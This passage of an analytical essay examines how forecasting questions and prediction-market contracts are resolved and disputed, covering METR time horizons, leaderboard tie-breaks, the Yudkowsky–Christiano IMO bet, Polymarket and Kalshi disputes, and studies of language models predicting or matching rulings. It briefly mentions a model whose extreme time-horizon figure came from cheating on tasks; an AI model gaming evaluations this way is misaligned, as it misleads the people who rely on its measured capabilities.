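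If the deadline had been later, the test itself would have changed. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 therefore spans two versions of the test, and anyone scoring it has to choose one or show that the two agree.

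Some of the new tasks also require human judgment to score. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. If ratings like these were used to calculate a time horizon, the result would depend partly on how the raters understood "useful", which, like "reliably", has borderline cases.

### Polymarket's tie-breakers

Polymarket runs contracts on which company will have the "best AI model" on a given date. "Best" is vague, because one model may write better code and another better prose, so the contracts use position on a public leaderboard instead. Visitors to the leaderboard compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and a formula turns the votes into scores. The scores alone may not identify a single winner, and the contracts have gradually added rules for reading the leaderboard.

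The leaderboard can apply "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting that attract votes regardless of the answer's content. One company may lead with the adjustment and another without it, so the contract has to specify whether the adjustment is on. It also has to specify whether it uses score or rank, because a leaderboard may give several models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate.

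Models can also tie on the displayed score. Under the rules, the unrounded values then decide the winner. If those are equal too, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Anthropic would beat Google, and Google would beat OpenAI.

The alphabetical tie-break is openly arbitrary, since a company's name has no bearing on how good its model is. It works because everyone can apply it in advance without judging the models, and because two companies with different names can't tie. It is also an acceptable way to make "best on the leaderboard" precise. If two models have exactly the same score, neither is clearly ahead, so choosing either one doesn't change any clear case.

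Using unrounded values is also arbitrary, though less obviously. Suppose two models have scores of 1,500.3 and 1,500.1, each with a margin of error of five points. Another day's votes could easily reverse their order, so the lead of 0.2 is almost no evidence of which model people prefer. Alphabetical order would be about as informative, and traders would know it beforehand. But people are more likely to mistake a result based on decimals for a finding, because the decimals look like part of the measurement.

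How much relevance the question loses to a tie-breaker depends on how often the tie-breaker applies. Suppose Google and OpenAI are equally likely to lead, and there is a 6 per cent chance that they tie. If ties are broken alphabetically, a Google share is worth 53 cents and an OpenAI share 47, although traders think the two models are equally good. With unrounded values, exact ties should be so rare that the alphabet hardly affects the prices. Most of the loss of relevance comes from defining "best" by the preferences of people who vote on one website, which more detailed tie-breakers can't fix.

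### Naming one source and one time

An author could object that these cases show only careless drafting. A question can name a source and a time, such as "the highest 50% horizon displayed on METR's time-horizon page at noon UTC on 30 June 2026". The resolver reads a number and compares it with the threshold. She doesn't need to know which runs were cheating or whether METR's curve fits well, because METR has already made those decisions. Howard's clairvoyant could answer without asking for clarification. If this view is right, people should seldom dispute questions with a numerical source.

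Naming a source and a time settles many borderline cases. Sol's three figures don't count toward the 24-hour question because none of them was on the named page. Later revisions to FrontierMath scores don't change the answer either, because the score displayed at the deadline counts even if Epoch corrects it a week later. In early June 2026, this rule would still have given a clear answer, though Epoch had already announced that about a third of the test's problems probably had errors.

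The approach works less well when a source starts publishing more than one number. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) compared the company's own harness with a single "official harness". In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, while Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. That September, ARC Prize announced that it would report results from both its Standard and its Provider Adapter harness. An author who named the leaderboard in the spring would have seen one kind of score for language models. By the autumn, even a carefully written clause would have had two readings, which is an example of open texture in a numerical criterion.

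A source may also publish no figure for a model. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and may skip some releases. It publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". A question that names the page therefore leaves this judgment to METR instead of the resolver, and METR decides for other reasons and has no duty to the forecasters. The question could resolve No because no model had a horizon above 24 hours, or because METR had not measured such a model well enough to publish its horizon.

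If a source might give several figures, a question's author can specify that the highest counts. This rule requires no judgment and covers cases nobody foresaw. It selects 99.9 per cent for Astra. But if the named source is everything METR publishes, it selects the figure of over 270 hours for Sol, and the 24-hour question resolves Yes because the model cheated.

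## Disputed resolutions, case by case

A careful reader can imagine a borderline case for almost any resolution criteria. Records of disputes show which kinds occur in practice and how resolvers handle them.

### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued over how soon an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which high-school students try to solve three problems in four and a half hours on each of two days. Christiano (2022) recorded their odds of a gold by 2025 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. His were 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky's were at least 16 per cent.

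A Manifold user called Austin copied the terms into the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The terms require an AI built before the Olympiad to win gold under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems. The market resolves Yes if either man acknowledges that this has happened.

The answer therefore depends on what two people say about the event. If each has an independent 60 per cent chance of acknowledging a doubtful success, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent, so the word "either" makes Yes more likely in doubtful cases. Austin confirmed on Manifold that he would rule Yes even if the two disagreed, though he would let them confer first. "Acknowledge" is also vague. One trader worried that someone might claim to have been right in spirit while admitting he had lost by the letter of the bet.

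The two men had also described different events. The Grand Challenge required the AI's developers to publish it before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his prediction to require only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025. Christiano kept the condition that the AI be built before the Olympiad. A system finished in October 2025 and tested on that July's problems could satisfy Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's. Austin changed the title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025", but this didn't remove the ambiguity.

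In early 2025, a trader suggested testing o3-mini, a new OpenAI model, on the 2024 Olympiad problems. He thought a gold score would count as long as the model had never seen the problems. Another trader replied that the score could not count because the model was built after the contest. Christiano then wrote on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

Traders also asked who would grade the proofs. Before the contest, Christiano said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, with no partial credit. If the grading was seriously uncertain, he would resolve his side of the bet to his own probability that the proofs deserved full marks. A company could let its system write many proofs and choose one, but it could not make a hundred separate attempts and report whichever got gold. Without that restriction, a system with a 2 per cent chance of gold per attempt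 would have about an 87 per cent chance of at least one gold in a hundred independent attempts.

If a company reported times only for the problems its system solved, he would assume that the system had divided its remaining time equally among the others. If it solved one of a day's three problems almost instantly, it would have two and a quarter hours for each of the other two, so he would credit a proof that took two hours but not one that took three. In three places he added that he doubted any of this would come up.

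On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-level score by an experimental model (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google announced one two days later. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both systems solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI had not arranged official grading and used three former medalists, who all had to agree.

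OpenAI had no points to spare, so a flaw in any one proof would have lost it the gold. If each of its five proofs had independently had a 95 per cent chance of getting full marks from official graders, its chance of gold would have been 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. One commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* thought that fairer judges might have put the score slightly below the threshold. But OpenAI published the proofs, and *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says someone would probably have spotted a mistake serious enough to lose points.

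The same article quotes a broader objection from the mathematician Terence Tao. He argued that students who might miss a bronze medal under normal conditions could reliably reach gold if they had several days per problem, worked as a team, or let their leader submit only the best answers. The leader could also silently withdraw the team after a bad result. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported score whose method had not been disclosed in advance. The companies could supply most of the missing information he wanted.

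The market's terms require only that "an AI" succeed, so Google's result was enough, whatever the doubts about OpenAI's grading. In Metaculus question 3479, by contrast, a system must meet every condition, so one clear failure settles the answer. Google's score was officially graded, and the company said its system kept to the time limit. Its attempt also came soon enough after the contest to qualify for Christiano's policy of giving developers the benefit of the doubt about late adjustments.

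Readers of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* still disagreed about OpenAI's announcement. One thought it did not yet meet the standards of the bet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another believed the result met Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability. By then, the Manifold market had jumped from 45 per cent on 12 July to 93 per cent.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says the outcome of the bet is not "super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved it. But he had given a separate probability, 4 per cent, for an AI solving that problem. The failure to solve it affects what can be inferred from the gold about the two men's wider disagreement, but not whether an AI got gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* had warned that medals are "a fickle metric", since the cutoff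 depends on how well that year's students do.

Manifold annulled the cash-prize version of the market on 9 December 2024, before the contest, and this is the only ruling that can be traced. A trader who asked why it had closed was told that the criteria were "not really good enough" for such a market. Manifold was already displaying the annulment in April 2025, so it was not a verdict on the 2025 results. The play-money version, which had the same text, stayed open, and no final ruling on it has come to light. A different Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, had resolved its entry for the Mathematical Olympiad as Yes by 22 July.

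### Whether a public model had won

A smaller market on the same Olympiad has a complete record. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) covered models that people outside the big laboratories could use. Its creator, who posts as Lovre, defined "publicly accessible" leniently. The public had to know about the model, and there had to be credible evidence that some people unaffiliated with its developer had used it to produce gold-winning solutions.

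After the contest, the testing project MathArena ran public models on the problems, and none came close to gold. Lovre called this a clear No and resolved the market on 29 July. A trader then cited a paper reporting better results from careful prompting, and asked whether Lovre should have allowed more time for such attempts. Lovre answered that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. He added, half joking, that he could get all six problems solved by pasting the solutions into the prompt and asking the model to repeat them.

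The disagreement in this exchange was over how much help a model can have before the solutions are no longer its own, not over whether the model was public. Including the proof in the prompt is clearly too much help, and telling the model to be rigorous clearly isn't. Suggesting induction for one particular problem is somewhere in between. Google's gold-winning system also had hints in its instructions, but they were about how to approach Olympiad problems in general, and Google presumably wrote them before seeing that year's problems. Lovre objected that people who already know the solutions can nudge a model towards them, even unintentionally.

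Lovre had promised to seek a consensus among traders if it was unclear whether a solution counted. He skipped this step because he thought the answer was clear. The trader who objected evidently thought it was at least arguable. They disagreed partly about whether the case was borderline, which under Lovre's rules determined whether traders should have a say in the ruling. Lovre did say that if someone found a prompting strategy that won gold on the 2025 problems, and the same strategy and models did about as well in 2026, he would admit his error and pay everyone who had bet on Yes twice what they would have won.

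Another author's Manifold market, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, defines public models differently. A model qualifies if it is publicly available or described in detail in a public paper. AlphaProof, an internal Google system that Lovre expressly excluded, could therefore have qualified through a detailed paper. Traders still gave the market only a 6 per cent chance of resolving yes in August.

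### A gold that the named sources did not award

Polymarket ran a contract with nearly the same headline as the Yudkowsky–Christiano market. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of the contract's trades, shows about $1 million in volume from 929 traders. According to its opening sentence, the contract resolves Yes if "any AI gets a gold medal" at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. The text then names two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad (AIMO), a separate prize. The contract resolves Yes if either source demonstrates that an AI has won "the challenge/prize".

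After July, a trader who read only the opening sentence could have thought that Google's officially graded score was enough, but the full text suggested that an AI had to win the Grand Challenge or the AIMO prize. Google and OpenAI had used unreleased experimental models, which could not meet the Grand Challenge's requirement of prior publication. The last recorded trades priced a Yes share at a tenth of a cent, which points to a No. The trades don't show who ruled or on what grounds, but the stricter reading would explain the price. If that reading prevailed, the condition that Yudkowsky had called a foolish obstacle kept the contract from resolving Yes, as he had feared would happen to his own prediction.

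The outcome of Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* depends on verification from the IMO Grand Challenge Committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO prize. Neither source is the IMO, and each had its own standard for what an AI must do to win. The contract has a similar weakness to the question about North Korea's missile, which resolved No because the Department of Defense never confirmed the launch.

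Polymarket kept the two sources for the following year's contract. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* lists Yes shares at 82 cents before the 2026 Olympiad. Traders may have expected one of the sources to certify a winner this time, or they may have read only the headline. With 99 traders and about $6,000 in volume, the price is weak evidence for either explanation. Even if a company announced a perfect score, the contract would resolve No unless one of the two sources recognized it.

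A doubtful term can also affect more than one contract. Struct's *Nothing Ever Happens AI Edition* records a Polymarket contract for betting that none of a list of AI milestones, including "AI wins IMO gold medal", would happen in 2025. If Google's score counts as a gold medal, that bet loses even if nothing else on the list happened.

### Zelensky's suit

Polymarket's contract on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025 drew over $200 million in trading, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026). The contract would resolve Yes if he appeared publicly in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others disagreed because it lacked traditional elements such as a matching set or a tie.

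Users formally proposed both Yes and No and challenged both proposals, which sent the question to a vote by holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. They chose No. Traders who had backed Yes complained that the vote was too centralized and the interpretation subjective. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

This is vagueness in the strict sense. Everyone could see the clothes in photographs, and even a clairvoyant who knew every detail of them would have had to ask what counts as a suit. A missing tie alone can't disqualify a suit, since plenty of men wear suits without ties. A jacket and trousers that don't match are a stronger reason for No, but how closely they have to match is a matter of degree.

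The 40-day window also made a doubtful case more likely. Suppose Zelensky never wore anything that was clearly a suit, and on any given day there was a 3 per cent chance that he wore an outfit people would disagree about. The chance of at least one such outfit in 40 days is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 per cent. One such outfit would put the whole question in doubt, unless he wore something that was clearly a suit on another day.

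### Cardi B's performance

Polymarket counted Cardi B's Super Bowl appearance as a performance. Kalshi, which had stricter rules and more than $47 million in trading, froze its market and settled at the last price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

A trader who held one Yes share on Polymarket and one No share on Kalshi collected $1.74, while one who held the opposite pair collected $0.26. Either pair would have paid $1 if the two contracts had been about the same event and each had resolved Yes or No.

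Steptoe reports that a trader who had backed Yes on Kalshi complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator, and asked for roughly $3,700, the extra amount 5,000 Yes shares would have paid at $1 each instead of 26 cents. The complaint alleges that the settlement broke the Commodity Exchange Act. The regulator distanced itself from the dispute, saying that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks, which it does not write.

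Settling at the last price avoids choosing between the readings, but if traders came to expect it, a trader with many Yes shares could gain by buying a few more at a high price just before the freeze. The last price would then depend on who traded last and would be little evidence of whether anyone sang.

### Contracts on Iran and Venezuela

Military contracts usually have the form "Will this happen by that date?" In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) examined 32 Polymarket contracts from publicly documented episodes of suspected insider trading. To measure how far prices had moved before each event became public, he needed to know when the event occurred. The classification program he used could not establish what kind of event would settle 14 of the contracts. Nechepurenko blames wording such as "strike", "custody" and "out as Supreme Leader".

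He adds that the pattern includes all six contracts on the 2026 conflict between the United States and Iran and all twelve on the US operation in Venezuela. Those would total 18, so the count of 14 is only approximate.

The word "strike" is vague. A missile that destroys an Iranian air base is a strike, but it is less clear whether the word covers American soldiers who land in Iran to rescue a pilot and exchange fire with guards. A trader who bought Yes would stress that the soldiers used force on Iranian soil, while one who bought No would stress that they came to get someone out, not to destroy anything. The phrase "out as Supreme Leader" is ambiguous as well as vague, because it could mean losing the title or losing the power that goes with it.

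Deadlines also raise doubts about when an event happened. Nechepurenko had an AI model search the news for the date of each event, then checked 50 of the contracts with an independent second pass. The two passes gave the same date in 57.8 per cent of cases overall, and in 78.9 per cent of cases involving military events and company disclosures, but in only 35.7 per cent of those involving formal regulatory decisions, which tend to go through several stages. Some of the disagreement must come from search errors. Still, if a regulator votes in May and publishes its decision in June, a contract with a deadline of 31 May can resolve either way unless its text specifies which stage counts.

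AI products also reach the public in stages. Google planned to give a version of its Olympiad model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, before offering it to paying subscribers. A contract on whether Google would "release" the model by a date between those two steps would be ambiguous in the same way.

### What caused the disputes

| Case | What was unclear | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The Olympiad bet | Whether the AI had to exist before the Olympiad or only by the end of the year | Ambiguity |
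| OpenAI's self-graded gold | Whether official graders would have given full marks | Missing information |
| The public model | How much help a model may have | Vagueness, including doubt about whether the case was clear |
| Polymarket's Olympiad contract | Whether the headline or the named sources decide | A source that doesn't match the headline |
| Zelensky's suit | Whether his jacket and trousers made a suit | Vagueness |
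| Cardi B on Polymarket | Whether dancing and mouthing lyrics is performing | Vagueness |
| Cardi B on Kalshi | Whether she made a sound, and whether it was singing | Missing information, then vagueness |
| Iran and Venezuela | What counts as a strike, as custody or as being out | Vagueness and ambiguity |

Vagueness is the most common entry, but better drafting could have prevented several of these disputes. Austin could have asked Yudkowsky and Christiano to agree on one deadline before he opened the market. Polymarket could have named the IMO itself as a source. The suit dispute would have been harder to prevent, because whoever wrote the question would have needed to foresee that Zelensky might wear something so close to a suit. A rule that the jacket and trousers must be of the same cloth would have settled most outfits.

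Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from outside developments, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation, rather than from wording. They gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket events and 549 undisputed ones, with no information about what happened later. The best model classified 57 per cent of the events correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

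That conclusion seems too strong. The models may have been poor at spotting troublesome wording. Even a perfect reader of the rules would have missed many disputes, because a vague word causes no trouble until an event is hard to classify under it. If Zelensky had spent the 40 days in military-style clothing, or had put on a matching suit and tie, the same rules would have given a clear answer. The suit dispute arose from the vague word and the unusual outfit together, so it makes little sense to attribute it to either alone.

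The table can't show how common each cause is, because people write up disputes but have little reason to report questions that resolve without one. For example, Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* depended on statements from OpenAI or its "key executives", a phrase with obvious borderline cases. It resolved No on 8 August 2025, apparently without complaint.

Some disputes also get more coverage than others because they make better stories. Suppose 20 of every 100 disputes are about a vague word and 80 are about late or missing facts. If journalists and researchers write up half of the first group and one in eight of the second, they will publish ten of each, and vagueness will seem to cause half of all disputes when it causes a fifth. The argument over a president's jacket was easy to follow and involved $200 million. Lovre's market had traded only about 10,000 units of play money,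 and its dispute is on record mainly because Manifold keeps traders' comments next to the ruling.

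## How often resolutions are disputed, and how far language models agree with the rulings

Polymarket logs formal challenges whether or not anyone writes about them, so its records largely avoid the bias towards disputes that make good stories. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) covers 802,863 markets, nearly all of those that the platform listed between January 2023 and May 2026 and later resolved. The dispute log exists for 529,408 of them, and traders disputed 1,634 of these (0.31 per cent).

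### What counts as a dispute

To resolve a Polymarket market, someone proposes an outcome to UMA's "optimistic oracle" and posts a bond, a deposit they can lose. The outcome becomes final unless someone else posts a bond and challenges it in time. The challenge window lasts two hours to two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

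A challenge doesn't always lead to a token vote. Nechepurenko (2026) explains in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* that a first dispute can reset the question so that someone proposes an outcome again, usually within the hour. If nobody challenges the second proposal, the market resolves without a vote. The oracle can also return an answer of "too early to say", which leaves the question open. Some disputes may therefore be only about timing, not what the words mean.

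The dispute rate depends on the denominator. Nechepurenko counts 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, about 1 per cent, and Kota reports that about 1.5 per cent of UMA proposals are disputed. Wen and colleagues found that 558 of the 140,582 events Polymarket had listed by late October 2025 were disputed, or 0.4 per cent. Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample runs later and has a different mix of markets. About three-quarters of their markets date from 2026, when Polymarket was adding short, repetitive markets in bulk. In 43 per cent of the full sample, the question is whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall within 15 minutes.

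Disputes are more common in markets with more money at stake. Disputed markets account for 8.6 per cent of the trading volume in the markets with logs, and the average disputed market traded about 30 times as much as the average undisputed one. Larger markets have more people checking the outcome, some with a strong reason to challenge it. Suppose a trader loses $750 if her challenge fails, and holds 10,000 shares that pay $1 each if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. Challenging is worthwhile if she has more than about a 7 per cent chance of winning, even if she thinks the proposed outcome is correct. With only 100 shares, she would need a chance of about 88 per cent. A borderline case that leads to a dispute in a large market might therefore go unchallenged in a small one.

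### Which markets people dispute

Mahrous and Di Pietro sort markets by the source that settles them.

| Source that settles the market | Markets with a dispute log | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Sports official | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
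| Entertainment-industry reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

Markets on whether a public figure or news outlet will mention a keyword have a dispute rate of 1.64 per cent. Mahrous and Di Pietro find the pattern intuitive, because people seldom dispute a source that reports a number but more often dispute one that requires interpreting media coverage.

The lowest and highest rates in the table are the least certain. The lowest is based on about three disputes. The highest is based on 18, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2.4 to 5.9 per cent. The rates in the middle are more certain. Markets that rely on their description alone make up 24 per cent of markets with logs but about half of all disputes.

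Among question templates, the 15-minute cryptocurrency markets have a dispute rate of 0.40 per cent, and markets on daily temperature ranges have a rate of 0.39 per cent. Both rates are above the average for all markets, although "higher after 15 minutes" is a very precise criterion. Some of these disputes may come from hasty or automated proposals, or from confusion about which price or weather station counts. Vague wording is unlikely to explain most of them. Borderline cases are easier to imagine in markets on what Donald Trump or the political media will mention, which have a dispute rate of 1.00 per cent. Examples include a plural, a mispronounced name or a word that a speaker reads out from someone else's letter.

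### Comparing similar markets

A raw difference in dispute rates may reflect the markets' subjects instead of their wording. Election markets, for instance, may have longer rules than tennis markets, and people may dispute them more often for other reasons. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore matched each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. They compared 1,634 disputed markets with 6,520 undisputed ones.

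The results are odds ratios. The odds of a dispute are the number of disputed markets divided by the number of undisputed ones. Because disputes are rare, an odds ratio of 2 means a dispute is about twice as likely.

Their most stable result concerns readability, measured by the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which uses sentence and word length to estimate how many years of American schooling a reader needs. Each additional grade is associated with 23 per cent higher odds of a dispute (95 per cent confidence interval: 14 to 34 per cent). If the relationship holds over four grades, the odds rise by a factor of 1.23⁴, or about 2.3, which would raise an average market's chance of a dispute from 0.31 to 0.7 per cent.

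However, readability is a poor measure of vagueness. "Will the new model be good?" is easy to read but has many borderline cases, while a rule with a dozen precise exceptions may be hard to read and have very few. Hard-to-read questions could be disputed because traders misread them, or because question writers use long rules for complicated events.

Since the matched markets share a type of source, Mahrous and Di Pietro used separate models to study sources. The odds of a dispute are about 4.9 times as high for markets with no identifiable source as for markets with a mechanical feed, though some markets in the first group may name a source that the classification program failed to recognize. Relative to markets with no identifiable source, the odds ratio is 0.56 for markets with a free public source and 0.18 for those with a paywalled or otherwise restricted source. Difficulty in verifying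 outcomes cannot by itself explain the lower odds for restricted sources, because it should make disputes more likely with restricted sources than with free ones. Restricted sources may lead to fewer disputes because they are professional data services with clear figures, or because few traders can open them, so few notice anything to challenge.

### Why edge-case clauses go with more disputes

Mahrous and Di Pietro searched each market's text for a fixed list of edge cases, such as postponement, cancellation, a tie or an unavailable source. Markets that mention at least one have 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, which seems to be the most damaging result for the case for careful drafting. Among the markets that mention any, however, those that cover more of the list have lower odds of a dispute (odds ratio 0.25).

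Their explanation is that authors add these clauses when they expect trouble. People who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to patients at risk, but the medicine may still help. Edge-case clauses could likewise make disputes less likely. Suppose Polymarket lists 10,000 routine markets and 1,000 troublesome ones. Without a clause, the routine markets have one dispute per 1,000 and the troublesome ones have ten. A clause halves the risk in both groups, and authors add one to a tenth of the routine markets and four-fifths of the troublesome ones. The 1,800 markets with a clause then have 4.5 disputes on average, or 0.25 per cent, and the 9,200 without one have 11, or 0.12 per cent. The dispute rate is about twice as high for markets with clauses, even though every clause made a dispute less likely.

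Once authors have identified the risky markets, the benefit of thorough drafting can become visible, which would explain the lower odds among markets with fuller coverage. Matching by topic doesn't remove the problem, because an author may know that one election is more likely than another to end in a recount.

The figures also fit a less favorable explanation, in which one clause can be worse than none because it may give traders something new to argue about, as Kalshi's definition of "perform" did at the Super Bowl. Several clauses would be better than one because the others can settle questions the first one raises. For example, if a question has only a clause on cancellation, traders could argue over whether a match that moves to next month counts as cancelled. A second clause on postponement would settle that.

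Rules can also change after a market opens. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications that market creators issued after listing. If any descriptions in Mahrous and Di Pietro's data include wording added after launch, some clauses will be responses to problems that had already arisen.

Mahrous and Di Pietro present all these results as associations and suggest field experiments that vary the contracts. Polymarket could add a standard set of clauses to a random half of similar new markets. If the clauses halved a dispute rate of 0.31 per cent, Polymarket would need about 15,000 markets in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. That seems feasible, since nearly 600,000 markets in the sample date from 2026.

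### Predicting disputes from the text

Mahrous and Di Pietro also tested how well a statistical model could predict disputes from a market's listing. Its AUC was 0.78, which means that it ranks a randomly chosen disputed market as riskier than a randomly chosen undisputed one 78 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

The model is useful for ranking markets by risk but not for identifying individual disputes. The 5 per cent of markets that it ranks as riskiest contain 27 per cent of all disputes, but traders dispute only about 1.7 per cent of those markets, or about one in 60. Average precision, which summarizes how many of the markets ranked high on the list are actually disputed, is 0.012, compared with 0.0031 for a random list.

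In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described in the last section, the best language model was right about 57 per cent of the markets in a set where half were disputed. The difference between AUC and accuracy as measures explains only part of the gap. If the risk scores of disputed and undisputed markets follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.78 corresponds to about 71 per cent accuracy on such a set with the best cutoff.

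Wen and colleagues' best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted a dispute for 34 per cent of the disputed markets and 20 per cent of the undisputed ones. Its cutoff for predicting a dispute was too high. Under the same assumption about bell curves, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.62, and a better cutoff would have raised the model's accuracy only to about 58 per cent.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the information each model had. Mahrous and Di Pietro trained their statistical model on hundreds of thousands of markets with known results, and it could use the topic, the listing date, the planned duration and the type of source. The language models had only the rules, the dates and twelve examples. They had to judge from the wording what the statistical model could learn from past disputes, such as that keyword markets are disputed more often than tennis markets.

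GPT-4o was right only 40 per cent of the time, which is too far below 50 per cent to be bad luck with 1,098 markets. It predicted a dispute for 46 per cent of the undisputed markets and only 26 per cent of the disputed ones. Reversing all its answers would have given 60 per cent accuracy, higher than any model in the test. One possible reason is that it treated careful rules as a sign that a dispute was unlikely, when market authors write careful rules for markets they expect to cause trouble. Wen and colleagues don't test this, but it would fit the result on edge-case clauses.

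The two studies agree that nobody can yet predict from the text which individual markets will be disputed. Wen and colleagues go further and conclude that wording plays no decisive role, but readability and edge-case clauses are associated with disputes even among markets on the same topic.

### Doubtful cases that never become disputes

A dispute log leaves out doubts that were settled earlier. Nechepurenko paired clarifications with the outcome requests they affected, and in 83 per cent of the pairs the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. Creators issued 1,549 clarifications, nearly as many as the 1,604 disputes. Some clarifications probably corrected slips or added dates. Others must have settled doubts that would otherwise have led to disputes, and the dispute statistics show those markets as trouble-free.

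The log also omits cases in which everyone accepted a doubtful outcome. If a market has only $200 at stake, its traders may let a questionable proposal stand. Another 3,491 markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's full sample, or 0.4 per cent, ended in an even split, a void or some other settlement instead of Yes or No. Some of these may have been borderline, but an even split can also follow clearly from a rule about ties or cancelled matches.

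Slow resolutions are no better as a measure of ambiguity. *From Public Evidence to Contractual Outcome* (2026), a study of Kalshi, distinguishes when the event happens, when a source is published, when public evidence becomes sufficient under the contract, and when the platform rules. A delay can come from a late source, a waiting period in the contract or the platform's review, as well as from ambiguity. Sufficient evidence can also become insufficient if the source issues a correction.

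The dispute rate could be higher or lower than the rate of borderline cases, because it includes mistakes, premature proposals and challenges made for gain, but leaves out doubts that nobody pursued.

### Language models and the final rulings

Wen and colleagues also tested whether language models reach the same answer as the official process on 259 disputed markets that had since resolved. Five models each searched the web and applied Polymarket's rules to every market three times, and each model's majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final resolution in 232 markets, or 89.58 per cent, Qwen Max in 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228. GPT-4o reached 78 per cent, and a version of it built for web search reached 71 per cent.

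The baseline for these figures should be higher than 50 per cent, because more forecasting questions resolve No than Yes. If 70 per cent of the 259 markets resolved No, a program that always answered No would have done about as well as the weakest model and much worse than the best ones.

It is also uncertain how many of the 259 outcomes came from a vote. Wen and colleagues describe a typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Under the reset rule that Nechepurenko describes, such a market could have resolved without a vote because nobody challenged the second proposal. If many of the 259 ended this way, the models were often agreeing with an answer that traders had stopped contesting, which should be easier than predicting a divided vote.

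Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before the decision, but that is hard to enforce on the open web. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) avoided general search engines in its experiment because a page can change after publication while still showing its original date. A model might also have found the market's price from shortly before the ruling, which would have shown what traders expected.

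A model can misinterpret a rule the same way every time, so repeating a question doesn't show whether the answer is right. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for 86 per cent of markets, nearly as often as DeepSeek, but its answers matched far fewer of the final resolutions.

Agreement between different models also adds less evidence than it seems to. Kota gave three models the same news sources and asked them to resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions, most of them presumably undisputed. Each model matched Kalshi's ruling a little over 81 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the three matched it 83 per cent of the time. The vote would have matched about 91 per cent of the time if the models' errors had been independent, but they tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 per cent of the time.

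Accuracy fell to 76 per cent when the models discussed the questions, each reading the others' arguments before giving a final answer. Of the 1,170 questions that Kota could compare directly, a confidence-weighted vote without discussion was right on 117 that the discussing models got wrong, and the reverse happened on 37. Kota attributes this to models abandoning correct answers in response to confident but mistaken arguments.

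These models did worse on ordinary questions than Wen and colleagues' best models did on disputed ones. Missing information probably explains much of the difference, because Kota's models could read only a fixed set of up to ten sources, while Wen and colleagues' could search for themselves. Kota attributes the low scores on cryptocurrency and company questions partly to ambiguous criteria, but his example, whether a token will reach a certain price by a certain date, has hardly any borderline cases, though it may need to name an exchange.

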